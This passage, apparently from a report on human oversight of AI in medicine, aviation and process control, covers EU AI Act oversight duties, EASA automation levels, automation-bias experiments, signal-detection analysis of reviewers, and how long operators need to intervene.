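Article 14 is mostly about the provider, which must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the provider must enable the overseers to:

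- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or not use the system at all;
- stop the system, by a button or a similar procedure, so that it halts in a safe state.

The last requirement is harder to meet for some processes than for others. A radiologist can stop scan-reading software at any moment and read the scans herself. But in a distillation column, the liquid keeps boiling after the AI stops, so a safe halt requires another controller or a person to take over the valves immediately.

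Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and to give them the support they need. The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions for use, monitor how the system runs, and keep its logs for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed presents a risk, it must suspend the system and inform the provider and the authorities.

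Neither article specifies how an employer should establish that an overseer is competent, or how often it should check again. Both also leave unclear whether competence means skill with the AI system or at the task itself. A hospital could plausibly argue that a radiologist meets the standard if she has passed a course on the software and can list its weaknesses, even if she has not read a mammogram without a risk score for five years. The point about automation bias is similarly weak, because a person can know about the tendency and still show it.

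The Act could hardly prescribe a number of medical scans, since it also covers hiring software and exam marking. Aviation authorities can write recent-practice rules for pilots because they know which task they are regulating. "Necessary competence" can also be read as a continuing duty, because a deployer whose overseer has lost the skill no longer has a competent person in the role. Guidelines may eventually settle the question. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), a proposal to amend the Act, listed guidance on deployers' obligations among the documents in preparation and stated that training obligations for deployers of high-risk systems would remain.

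### When the duties apply, and where

The final version of that amendment, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and postponed the rules for high-risk systems. According to the law firm Matheson's *EU Parliament Approves Amendments To The AI Act* (2026), the rules will apply to stand-alone high-risk systems, including some used in critical infrastructure, from 2 December 2027, and to AI safety components of regulated products from 2 August 2028. No hospital or grid operator has therefore had to comply with Article 26 yet, and there is no enforcement record to show how strictly authorities will interpret it.

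The two articles reach the three industries by different routes.

| Setting | How Article 14 reaches it | From |
|---|---|---|
| AI in medical devices | Directly, alongside medical device law | 2 August 2028 |
| AI safety components in electricity supply | Directly | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in machinery | Through requirements that the Commission is to write under the Machinery Regulation | When those requirements apply |
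| AI in aircraft and air traffic control | Through aviation rules that take it into account | When those rules apply |
| AI control of a chemical process | Probably not at all, unless the AI is a safety component of a regulated product such as pressure equipment | – |

Medical manufacturers lobbied for a single set of rules under medical device law but did not get it. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, only a narrow group of devices that manufacturers can certify themselves, such as certain low-risk ones, may escape the high-risk class. SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* explains that the Commission will be able to reduce duplication by limiting how far the AI Act applies where the law for a product already contains similar AI requirements. How much of Article 14 will apply to a mammography tool in 2028 could therefore still change.

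*Digital Omnibus on AI*, by KAN, the German body that represents occupational safety interests in standardisation, reports that requirements for high-risk AI in machinery will in future appear only in the Machinery Regulation. The AI Act covers process control least. Its high-risk list includes the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity but not chemical manufacturing, so a European copy of the Yokkaichi column would probably have no legally defined overseer under the Act. Its operators would depend on ordinary process safety law, which was not written with learned controllers in mind.

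The Act applies least directly to aviation. Article 108 amends Europe's basic aviation law so that future aviation rules on AI must take account of the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act. That section includes the duty to design for oversight (Article 14) but not the duty to assign competent overseers (Article 26), so Article 108 does not require aviation rules to take account of the second duty. This matters less than it might elsewhere because pilots and controllers already need licences.

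### EASA's levels

EASA, which writes those aviation rules, told the aviation authorities in September 2026 that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. It suggested that they ask applicants whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations. How much a person has to do depends on how much the AI does, which EASA sorts into main levels numbered 0 to 3. The sublevels in the table follow *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post that explains the opening chapters of the agency's latest concept paper.

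| Level | What the AI does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information in the background | Has no direct contact with the AI |
| 1A | Sharpens what the person perceives | Makes every decision |
| 1B | Helps the person choose | Makes every decision |
| 2A | Decides and acts to help the person reach a goal | Oversees, and can override at any moment |
| 2B | Decides and acts as a teammate with a shared goal | Oversees, and can override at any moment |
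| 3A | Decides and acts with full authority | Safeguards from a distance and steps in when alerted |
| 3B | Decides and acts with full authority | Takes no part |

In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, cautions against any framework that could be read as granting AI operational authority, "even limited", in safety-critical contexts. The objection applies from EASA's Level 2, which by definition gives the AI limited authority. EASA answers that the person keeps oversight and can override the AI. But a machine-learned version of the F-16's ground-avoidance system would matter most when the pilot is unconscious and can do neither.

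EASA published its first draft rules on 10 November 2025 in NPA 2025-07, a Notice of Proposed Amendment, on which the public can comment before a rule is made. The proposal covers Levels 1 and 2 and sets general specifications for AI assurance, human factors and ethics. EASA told Halldale that the proposal initially limits how critical a function AI may perform, and that it does not allow a system to keep learning in operation. The restriction on learning helps the person overseeing the system, because the system's behaviour can change only when someone installs a documented update.

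The draft rules do not yet apply to any particular cockpit or control room. A second NPA is meant to change that by linking the general specifications to the existing rules for each area of aviation. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported that it was due in 2026. It had apparently not appeared by 10 September, when AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* described it as still to come and the first NPA as awaiting EASA's responses to comments. The head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals at Level 2 or 3A before 2035, and none at 3B until 2050. That may leave time to get the rules right, though forecasts that far ahead deserve little weight.

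### Remote and delegated oversight

In June 2026 EASA published Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper, which extends its guidance to Level 3. A concept paper sets out the agency's thinking ahead of future rules and is not binding. EASA (2026) said in its announcement that Level 3 would allow operations in which the human end user is "either remotely present, or not present during the operation".

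*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* says the concept paper describes two forms of oversight for when nobody is present. In remote oversight, a person intervenes only when the system alerts them. In delegated oversight, an independent technical system, which EASA calls an operational oversight system, emulates a human monitor. The post says that EASA designed both to satisfy Article 14. It is a secondary account of a 239-page document, so EASA's own text is the source to use for exact definitions.

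Remote oversight is still human oversight, but a limited form of it. The person can act but does not monitor the system, so she depends entirely on the alert. When it comes, she must respond without having followed the situation, like Bainbridge's operator responding to an alarm.

Delegated oversight is more doubtful as a form of human oversight. The argument for counting it is that people remain responsible at other points. Aviation Week's *Certifying Artificial Intelligence Is Key To Automating Air Mobility* quotes Guillaume Soudain, an EASA software expert, on an earlier version of the levels. He said that full oversight of the design phase was mandatory at every level, and that "None of these cases will fully escape human oversight." People would also choose what the monitoring system looks for, review its records and ground the fleet if the records looked bad. Gaube and colleagues would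 count much of that as systemic oversight. They also accept that real-time oversight may be infeasible for some complex systems, which might need guardrails set in advance.

Article 14 requires that natural persons be able to oversee a system while it is in use. Design work cannot meet that requirement, however thorough. Weekly review of the records might meet it, but then the reviewers provide the human oversight and the monitoring system is one of their tools. In Gaube and colleagues' template, the monitoring system would fill the box for oversight technology, which they mark as optional, and leave the box for personnel empty. Their definition requires one or more people to monitor and intervene.

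The argument against calling an independent monitor human oversight seems stronger, but that does not make the arrangement unsafe. Chemical plants rely on automatic shutdown systems, which are not usually called human oversight. An independent monitor in an aircraft could be an excellent safeguard against the failures its designers foresaw, but calling it human oversight would suggest that someone is there to deal with unforeseen failures. EASA may have some legal freedom to use the term, because aviation rules need only take Article 14 into account, but an accurate label would be automatic protection with systemic human oversight behind it.

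### The American test for decision support

In the United States, whether medical device rules apply to software can depend on human review. In 2016 Congress excluded some clinical software from the definition of a medical device. To qualify for this exclusion, software must work with medical information, but not analyse medical images or signals, and must support a health professional's decisions. It must also let the professional independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, explains how it applies these criteria in its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, last revised in January 2026.

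By that test, software that reads mammograms is a device because it analyses images, even if it explains its results well. An algorithm that doses insulin from a glucose sensor is also a device. A program like the one in the Nairobi clinics might not be regulated as a device if it were sold in America and showed clinicians the basis for its warnings. Even that is debatable for a language model, since the reasons it gives may not reflect how it produced the warning.

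The European and American rules therefore give the clinician different roles. The AI Act adds human oversight to its other requirements for high-risk systems. Under the American test, a clinician's ability to check the software is a reason for the FDA not to check it first. EASA reasons similarly about AI tools used by aviation organisations, which may need no qualification if their outputs are fully and independently verified. However, EASA's condition is that someone does the verification, while the American condition is that the software makes review possible.

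Clinicians may have neither the time nor the skill to use that possibility. In the 2022 version of its guidance, the FDA noted that urgency makes automation bias worse because the user cannot adequately consider other information. Skill is harder to account for in a test of software. A doctor who has always worked with the program can find its reasons sensible and still have no diagnosis of her own to compare them with.

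## Detecting that the AI system is wrong

A clinician reviewing an AI system's recommendation has to decide whether it is right, usually before anyone knows the answer. An operator watching an AI controller move valves faces the same problem. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, analyse this task with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to describe how people pick out a faint signal from background noise. Here the signal is an error by the AI system, and the noise is anything that makes a correct output look wrong.

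### Hits, misses and false alarms

When the AI system is wrong, the reviewer either catches the error (a hit) or lets it through (a miss). If she challenges a correct output, that is a false alarm. Her hit rate is the share of errors that she catches, and her false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that she challenges.

Neither rate means much alone, because a reviewer who challenged everything would have a hit rate of 100%. The sensitivity index, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", combines them:

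d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It gives 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84% and about −1 for 16%. The theory assumes that every output looks suspicious to the reviewer to some degree. Errors look more suspicious on average, but the ranges for errors and correct outputs overlap, so some errors look less suspicious than some correct outputs. If both ranges follow bell curves of the same width, d′ is the distance between their centres in standard deviations. A d′ of 0 means that the reviewer cannot tell errors from correct outputs.

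Suppose an AI system produces 10,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong. The reviewer catches 70% of the errors and wrongly challenges 5% of the correct outputs. She therefore catches 70 errors, misses 30 and makes 495 needless challenges, and

d′ = z(0.70) − z(0.05) = 0.524 − (−1.645) ≈ 2.17.

The reviewer's judgement is good, yet only 70 of her 565 challenges are right, or about one in eight. Correct outputs outnumber errors by 99 to 1, so even a small false-alarm rate produces far more mistaken challenges than correct ones. Suppose the supplier improves the AI until only 10 outputs in 10,000 are wrong, while the reviewer's rates stay the same. She then catches 7 errors and makes about 500 mistaken challenges, so one challenge in 72 is right, and she reads more than 1,400 outputs for each error she catches. Both she and the colleagues who receive her challenges will have good reason to expect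 the next one to be mistaken.

She can respond by demanding stronger evidence before she challenges an output. This raises her threshold but doesn't change her ability to tell wrong outputs from correct ones. The table shows three thresholds for the original 10,000 outputs, all with a d′ of 2.17.

| Reviewer's threshold | Errors caught, of 100 | Needless challenges, of 9,900 correct outputs |
|---|---|---|
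| Suspicious | 95 | 2,970 |
| As in the example | 70 | 495 |
| Reluctant | 44 | 99 |

The best threshold depends on how common errors are and on what each mistake costs. In theory, the reviewer should challenge an output when her impression of it is at least k times as likely to come from an error as from a correct output, where

k = (correct outputs ÷ errors) × (cost of a needless challenge ÷ cost of a miss).

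If a miss and a needless challenge are equally bad, k is 99, and she should let almost everything through, catching only about 15 of the 100 errors. The middle row of the table corresponds to a k of about 3.4, which is right if a miss is about 29 times as bad as a needless challenge. A missed cancer is surely more than 29 times as bad as a needless second look at a scan, so a hospital might want a more suspicious reviewer. A needless shutdown of a chemical unit is far worse than a second look, and a plant that has other layers of protection might reasonably set the threshold higher.

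### What lowers detection

Missing information lowers d′ itself, because it makes errors and correct outputs look alike. In the hypothetical distillation column, the false temperature reading looked like a true one, and only the pressure and the valve position revealed the error. Gaube and colleagues list other clues that can help overseers, such as outputs that break a known rule of the field, disagreement with an outside benchmark, and signs that conditions differ from those in training. They warn that clues may arrive late or be spread across several systems. At Yokkaichi, the operators could infer little from an odd valve movement until they had learned what was normal for the AI controller.

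Attention also fades, and Bainbridge put the limit at about half an hour on a quiet display. However, a reviewer may catch fewer errors either because she is noticing less or because she has become more reluctant to challenge the system. Suppose her hit rate drops from 70% to 50% over a shift. If her false-alarm rate has also dropped, from 5% to 1.5%, her sensitivity (d′) is still 2.17, and she has only become more reluctant. If her false-alarm rate is still 5%, her d′ has fallen to 1.64, and she is noticing less. A supervisor might correct reluctance with clearer instructions, but a tired reviewer needs a break. An organisation that records only the errors people catch cannot tell which has happened.

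Boredom makes the work of detecting errors worse. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), groups of psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marking of 82 student answers, less than 15 seconds each. Participants often checked every answer in turn, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for the system's particular weaknesses or concentrating on borderline marks. Exam marking is not safety-critical, and the workshops focused more on participants' experience than on their accuracy, but the task is much like working through a queue of AI outputs in a hospital.

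Complacency means checking a usually reliable system less than the risk warrants. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed earlier experiments and concluded that complacency arises when people have several tasks at once and manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. Employers often install an AI system so that staff can do other work, and that work then draws their attention away from the AI.

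*Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (Wickens, Clegg and colleagues) links wrong advice to automation bias and missing advice to complacency, though many researchers use "automation bias" for both. Wrong advice gives users something to examine, but when the system gives no advice about a problem, they will find it only if they were already looking.

### Experiments with wrong advice

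*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) was an early test of how radiologists respond to wrong advice. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and rated each on BI-RADS, a standard set of categories for reporting breast images. With each mammogram they saw a rating that supposedly came from an AI system but was actually supplied by the researchers. The first 10 ratings were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the tool. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

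| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group rated fewer than half of the scans correctly when the suggestion was wrong. The gap between the columns may reflect both the benefit of correct suggestions and the harm of wrong ones. Every reading came with a suggestion, so the experiment cannot show how the radiologists would have rated the same scans alone.

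A later British study did include unaided readings and used a commercial product. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues tracked the eyes of ten readers from the National Health Service's breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers worked first without AI and then, six weeks later, with it. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the final set of 60 cases included 14 cancers that the AI had failed to mark. The median reader caught 71% of these cancers unaided and 39% with the AI, or roughly ten cancers against five or six. Any benefit from practice should have gone to the AI-assisted round, since it came second.

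Eye-tracking showed only small changes. On the cancers that the AI missed, readers fixed their gaze 0.44 times a second with AI and 0.47 times without it, and each fixation was slightly shorter with AI. These differences seem too small to explain so large a fall in detection. Perhaps readers looked at the tumours for nearly as long as before but dismissed them because the AI had not marked them.

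The same readers did better with AI on the 14 healthy cases that it had falsely marked, correctly clearing 39% with AI and 21% without it. The marks carried scores, which were only 10% to 35% in one published example. Low scores may have made readers less worried about the marked spots.

Less experienced readers may be more easily misled by false marks. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) tested nine readers on brain scans, including some on which the AI had marked a harmless blood vessel. Inexperienced readers called these scans normal in 19 of 30 readings without AI but only 7 of 30 with it. Moderately experienced readers did so in 18 without AI and 14 with it, and very experienced readers in 19 both times. Experience fully protected readers against false marks in this small study. It gave only partial protection against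 the wrong ratings in the Cologne mammography experiment and little against the missing marks in the British one.

Language models give advice differently, as a written diagnosis with supporting reasons. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) studied 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on using such models and evaluating their output. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o if they wanted. Half of the doctors were offered the model's original advice. For the other half, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the advice on three of the six cases.

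Doctors in the group with planted errors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% in the other group. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The group with planted errors also ranked the correct diagnosis first less often, in 76.1% of cases against 90.5%. NEJM Clinician reported that about 70% of the doctors consulted the model. If the scores average all six cases and the errors lowered scores only in the three cases that contained them, the difference in those three was about twice as large. Training did not prevent the harm, but every participant had received it, and no group worked without the model. The trial therefore cannot show how untrained doctors would have done, or whether wrong advice left doctors worse off than no advice.

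Researchers have also moved from written cases towards live consultations. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) is a randomised study in which an AI system made suggestions while doctors were still questioning the patient and forming ideas. It too reports signs of over-reliance.

All these studies contain far more AI errors than a hospital would tolerate. Dratsch and colleagues made 30% of the test suggestions wrong, and Qazi and colleagues planted errors in half of the cases. Frequent errors could make participants more suspicious than at work, in which case the experiments understate the problem. But participants may also have taken less care because no patient would suffer from a mistake in a test. The experiments are good evidence that skilled people follow wrong advice and miss what an AI fails to flag, but they do not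 give a rate that a hospital could use in a safety calculation.

They are also weak evidence of how useful the AI is overall. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) asked radiologists to read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer, with and without AI. With AI, they were better at ranking women with cancer as more suspicious than women without it. The Radiological Society of North America reported no evidence of a difference in sensitivity, specificity or reading time. An AI system can therefore help on an ordinary mix of cases while making people worse on the cases it gets wrong.

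These experiments are easy to run in medicine because researchers can collect scans with known diagnoses and count the correct readings. A process controller produces a continuous stream of small actions that doesn't divide naturally into outputs to count, and catching an error late may be as bad as missing it. People in control rooms and cockpits probably also tend to follow a reliable machine, but the percentages measured in medicine don't apply there.

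### Whether people and AI do better together

Gaube and colleagues distinguish three increasingly demanding aims for human oversight: taking over when the AI system fails, catching its errors, and achieving synergy, where the person and AI together perform better than either alone. Most of the statistical evidence is about synergy.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. It compared them using Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of the scores, with a correction for small samples. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever performed better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval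 −0.39 to −0.07).

About 85% of the results came from decision tasks, in which people chose from a fixed set of options, such as whether a hotel review was fake. For these tasks, g was −0.27. For tasks that involved creating something, such as text or images, g was 0.19, but this estimate came from only 34 results and could be due to chance. In more than 95% of the systems, the person received the AI's output and then made the final decision.

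The outcome depended strongly on who was better at the task. When people alone beat the AI alone, the combination did better than both, with a g of 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination fell short of it, with a g of −0.54. One research team ran the same experiment with different material, and the results illustrate the pattern:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
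| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves. On the hotel reviews, people did little better than guessing, so they presumably had no sound basis for overruling the AI. This is a hypothesis, but it fits signal detection theory, since a reviewer with a low d′ will overrule correct outputs nearly as readily as wrong ones.

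These results don't justify removing human reviewers from a hospital or plant, because the experiments measured average performance on ordinary tasks, while a safety backup is meant to prevent a few serious accidents. Suppose the reviewer who catches 70 errors and makes 495 needless challenges corrects every error she catches, but replaces a right answer with a wrong one in a fifth of the needless challenges. She removes 70 errors and adds 99, so the total rises from 100 to 129 and average accuracy falls from 99.0% to 98.7%. In a meta-analysis, this would count as a loss. But she would still be well worth employing if the 70 errors would have killed people and the 99 new ones led only to some repeat tests.

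The comparison with AI alone also assumes that the AI is working. A human backup has to cope with a failed sensor, a changed raw material or a system that is down for the day, and an average over ordinary cases includes few such events. The average also doesn't show whether someone could notice a fault in the sixth hour of a quiet shift. The meta-analysis does give a reason for caution about the common design in which a person gives final approval to every output of a system that performs better than she does. On average, she is likely to make the results worse, so the reason for keeping her has to be the harm she prevents.

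Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, later pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. Almost none of these studies were in the earlier analysis. People with AI again outperformed people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 results that allowed the comparison, they again did worse than whichever of the person or the AI performed better alone (g = −0.35). People with AI did better when each handled different parts of the task.

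AI agents carried out the search and extracted the data for that analysis, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so individual figures may contain errors. The analysis also leaves out scan-reading software and process controllers, which are not generative AI. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports the same pattern in a trial with 50 doctors. Those who could use GPT-4 scored 76% on difficult written cases, and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors evidently made little use of the good advice available to them, which is the opposite failure from following bad advice.

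### Countermeasures and their costs

If a reviewer records her own judgement before she sees the AI's answer, the AI cannot influence that judgement, and she can take another look at the cases where the two disagree. There is little direct evidence that this works, though the reasoning is attractive. *Augmentation or erosion?* lists forming a hypothesis before consulting the system as part of good practice, but it only proposes the benefit and does not estimate its size. MASAI did not test the practice, since radiologists saw the risk score from the start.

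An operator who judges a case before seeing the AI's answer does the whole task by hand, so the AI saves no labour at that step. In the British eye-tracking study, readers took a median of 25 seconds on scans with no AI marks. At that speed, reading 10,000 scans would take about 69 hours, plus the time to compare each reading with the AI's answer. The method suits decisions that arrive one at a time, such as a diagnosis or a diversion to another airport. It does not suit automatic valve control, because an operator cannot decide every valve movement before the controller makes it.

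A display of uncertainty is quicker to use. If the confidence ratings were reliable, the reviewer could focus on low-confidence outputs and check the rest quickly. In the 2024 meta-analysis, however, Vaccaro and colleagues found that showing the AI's confidence made no significant difference to joint performance. One likely reason is that an AI system can be confident and wrong, and a reviewer who relies on its rating then gives less attention to the errors she most needs to find.

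A confidence rating may work better if it comes from outside the AI system giving the advice. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 72 doctors diagnosed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained planted errors in three of the cases. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and, for each piece of advice, a traffic light and a numerical confidence rating generated by three language models from different families. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the group that saw only the advice (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

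This trial is probably the best evidence so far that a display can reduce automation bias, but it may overstate the method's benefit. The researchers inserted the errors deliberately, so the other models had no reason to share them. Models trained on similar text may make the same natural mistakes, and all three would then rate a wrong diagnosis green. The trial also tested the general accuracy figure and the case ratings together, so it is unclear which helped. A doctor can read a traffic light in a second or two, but a red one should lead to several minutes of checking, and running three more models on every case costs money.

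Explanations made no significant difference in the 2024 meta-analysis. In the 2026 one, people gained more from AI that provided explanations, but that result is exploratory because studies with explanations may also differ in other ways. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that many explanations are approximations computed after the prediction, and that a persuasive one may raise trust without helping people tell right answers from wrong ones.

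An explanation's usefulness probably depends on whether it makes checking the AI's answer easier than doing the task again. A mark on a scan shows a radiologist where to look, and she can judge the spot in seconds. A paragraph arguing for a rare disease takes longer to read, and testing the argument requires much of the same reasoning as making the diagnosis herself. Marks can add reading time too. In the eye-tracking study, median reading time rose from 25 seconds with no marks to 34 seconds with four or more, though scans with many marks may also have been harder to read. Nine extra seconds on each of 10,000 scans would add up to 25 hours.

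A second independent reader is the most expensive countermeasure, and its benefit is the easiest to calculate. Suppose two reviewers check the same 10,000 outputs, 100 of which are wrong. Each independently catches 70% of errors and challenges 5% of correct outputs, and either can raise a challenge. Both miss an error only 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3), so together they catch 91 of the 100 errors. Needless challenges rise to about 965, and the pair needs 20,000 reviews. Their joint d′ is about 2.64, higher than a single reviewer's, so they are better at telling errors from correct outputs and are not just challenging more often.

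The organisation could save time by sending the second reviewer only the outputs that the first has challenged. If the second reviewer must agree before a challenge stands, needless challenges fall from 495 to about 25, with only 565 extra reviews. But the pair catches just 49 errors, fewer than the first reviewer did alone, because nobody rechecks the 30 faulty outputs that the first reviewer missed, and the second rejects some of the first's correct challenges. This arrangement makes sense where a false alarm has very serious consequences, but not where the aim is to catch more errors.

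All of these figures assume that the two reviewers judge independently. If both see the same wrong AI answer, it may mislead both, and the second reading then adds much less than calculated. Independence requires hiding both the AI's answer and the first reviewer's decision from the second reviewer. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which the same incorrect advice reduced doctors' accuracy to a similar extent whether it was attributed to an AI system or a human expert. The ScreenTrustCAD study prevented wrong AI answers from misleading the radiologists by hiding the AI result from both of them.

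A second operator monitoring the distillation column would have seen the same false temperature on the same screen. Adding a second sensor instead would have taken no operator time until the two readings disagreed.

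## Intervening in time

An operator can prevent harm from an AI system's error only if she notices that something is wrong, understands what is happening, decides what to do and does it before the harm occurs. She must also act early enough for the process to respond. A distillation column, for example, stays hot for a while after she closes the steam valve.

### A budget in minutes

Suppose a cooling-water pump at a chemical plant begins to fail. The pressure in a column will reach a dangerous level in 10 minutes unless the operator reduces the heat. In this hypothetical example, she needs 9 minutes:

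| Step | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Notice that something is wrong | 1 |
| Understand what is happening | 3 |
| Decide what to do | 1 |
| Act | 1 |
| Wait for the process to respond | 3 |
| Total | 9 |

She has 1 minute to spare.

Now suppose an AI controller runs the column. As the pump weakens, the controller opens the cooling-water valve further, which keeps the pressure on target for the first 4 minutes. By then the valve is fully open, and the pressure starts to climb. The operator sees the first sign of trouble with 6 minutes left. She is as skilled as before and still needs 9 minutes, so she is 3 minutes short.

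This calculation assumes that the controller masks the fault without delaying the danger. If the extra cooling delayed the danger by 3 minutes, she would finish just in time, and a delay of 4 minutes would restore her original margin. Engineers can also preserve her time to respond by displaying how much the controller is compensating. A cooling valve that keeps opening while nothing else changes would reveal the failing pump long before the pressure changed.

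*Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) describes a Boeing 747 flight over the Pacific in which the autopilot compensated for a gradually failing engine. The pilot did not know about the engine until the autopilot failed too. The aircraft then stalled and fell thousands of feet before the crew recovered it. A crew on approach to a runway would not have had enough height to recover that late.

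A margin of 1 minute is also often too small, because 9 minutes is only an average. Suppose the time an operator needs follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 minutes. She would then need more than 10 minutes about 31% of the time. To reduce that to 10%, she would have to be given about 11.6 minutes. If the fault were hidden for the first 4 minutes, leaving her 6 minutes, she would be too late about 93% of the time. Very long response times are probably more common than a bell curve predicts, because an operator who misdiagnoses a fault may pursue the wrong explanation for a long time.

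Asking permission takes time too. When operators at Yokkaichi phoned to ask whether they could stop the AI, there was evidently time to wait for an answer. In the pump example, the operator has only one minute to spare, so a two-minute call would take a minute too long. When time is that short, the operator needs to already have authority to act when the upset begins.

The time available to intervene differs widely between industries. A flight crew near the ground may have seconds. A radiologist reading a screening mammogram can usually take a second look, or ask a colleague, without affecting the patient's chances. Closed-loop anaesthesia, in which a computer adjusts drug doses according to the patient's measurements, is much closer to the chemical plant in this respect. Ong, Merle and colleagues write in *Flight rules for clinical AI* (2026) that clinicians using such systems must know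 the operating limits and when to override the system or switch to manual control.

### How being out of the loop uses up the time

The pump example allowed the operator 1 minute to notice the fault and 3 minutes to understand it. Those times are probably too short for someone who has been watching a computer control the column, though they might be realistic for someone who has been controlling it by hand all evening.

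*Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) reviews the research on this difficulty. An operator who is out of the loop may take longer to detect a failure, decide whether to intervene and find the right action, or may be unable to do these things at all. The review cites a 1995 paper by Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris for the finding that being out of the loop makes operators less responsive. It also uses that paper's definition, in which the operator has lost one or more of three abilities: perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next. An operator who can't project can't tell how long she has left to act, and may still be diagnosing the problem when she should already be closing a valve.

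Kaber and Endsley tested how dividing work between a person and a computer in different ways affects the person's performance. Thirty university students watched coloured boxes move towards the centre of a screen at different speeds. They earned rewards for eliminating boxes and lost points for any that reached the centre. They could not eliminate every box, so they needed a strategy. The experiment compared ten levels of automation, from full manual control to full computer control. The levels differed in whether the student or the computer monitored the screen, devised strategies, selected one and carried it out.

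Each student completed four 10-minute trials. In two of them, the automation failed three times at random moments, and the student had to control everything by hand for a minute. In the other two, the researchers froze the simulation three times and asked what was on the screen, what it meant and what would happen next.

In normal operation, students dealt with the most boxes when they devised the strategy and the computer carried it out or helped to do so. They did worse with full manual control or when the computer helped to devise strategies. But *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), by the same two researchers, reported that people recovered less well from an automation failure if the computer had been carrying out the actions for them.

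This is a problem for designers, because the same help that benefits people every day leaves them worse prepared for a failure. The evidence is limited, though, because the students were not trained operators and ten minutes is too short for the boredom of a night shift to set in. The simulation also gave them manual control when the automation failed, so the failure trials tested how well they took over but revealed little about whether they would have noticed the failure themselves.

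Other experiments have tested how well people notice problems. Gouraud and colleagues describe one in which people without pilot training performed a simulated flying task. They detected more than 70% of failures when they watched the engine instruments themselves, but far fewer when automation watched the instruments and they had to catch its failures while steering and managing fuel. The drop disappeared when supervising the automation was their only task. In another study, air traffic controllers who passively watched recorded traffic were poor at spotting aircraft on conflicting paths.

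People do not always use the time that automation frees to think ahead, although doing so would shorten the later steps of an intervention. In a simulator study of pilots approaching an airport, Stephen Casner and Jonathan Schooler found that, at higher levels of automation, pilots who had no tasks to perform with the system were more likely to be thinking about unrelated matters than planning the rest of the flight.

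The size of these effects is harder to estimate for a real control room. Jamieson and Skraaning argue that models based on levels of automation have shown little ability to predict performance in complex process control. They want researchers to move from artificial tasks to the problems that designers of real plants face. To find out how long its operators need, a plant should therefore time them responding to unexpected faults on a simulator of its own process.

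### Where the sequence broke

Aircraft have crashed when the steps took too long. In 2013, the crew of Asiana Airlines Flight 214, a Boeing 777, relied on the autothrottle, which adjusts engine thrust, to maintain their speed as they approached San Francisco. According to Ong and colleagues, the pilots did not realise that they had put it in a mode that did not control airspeed. The aircraft became too slow to stay in the air.

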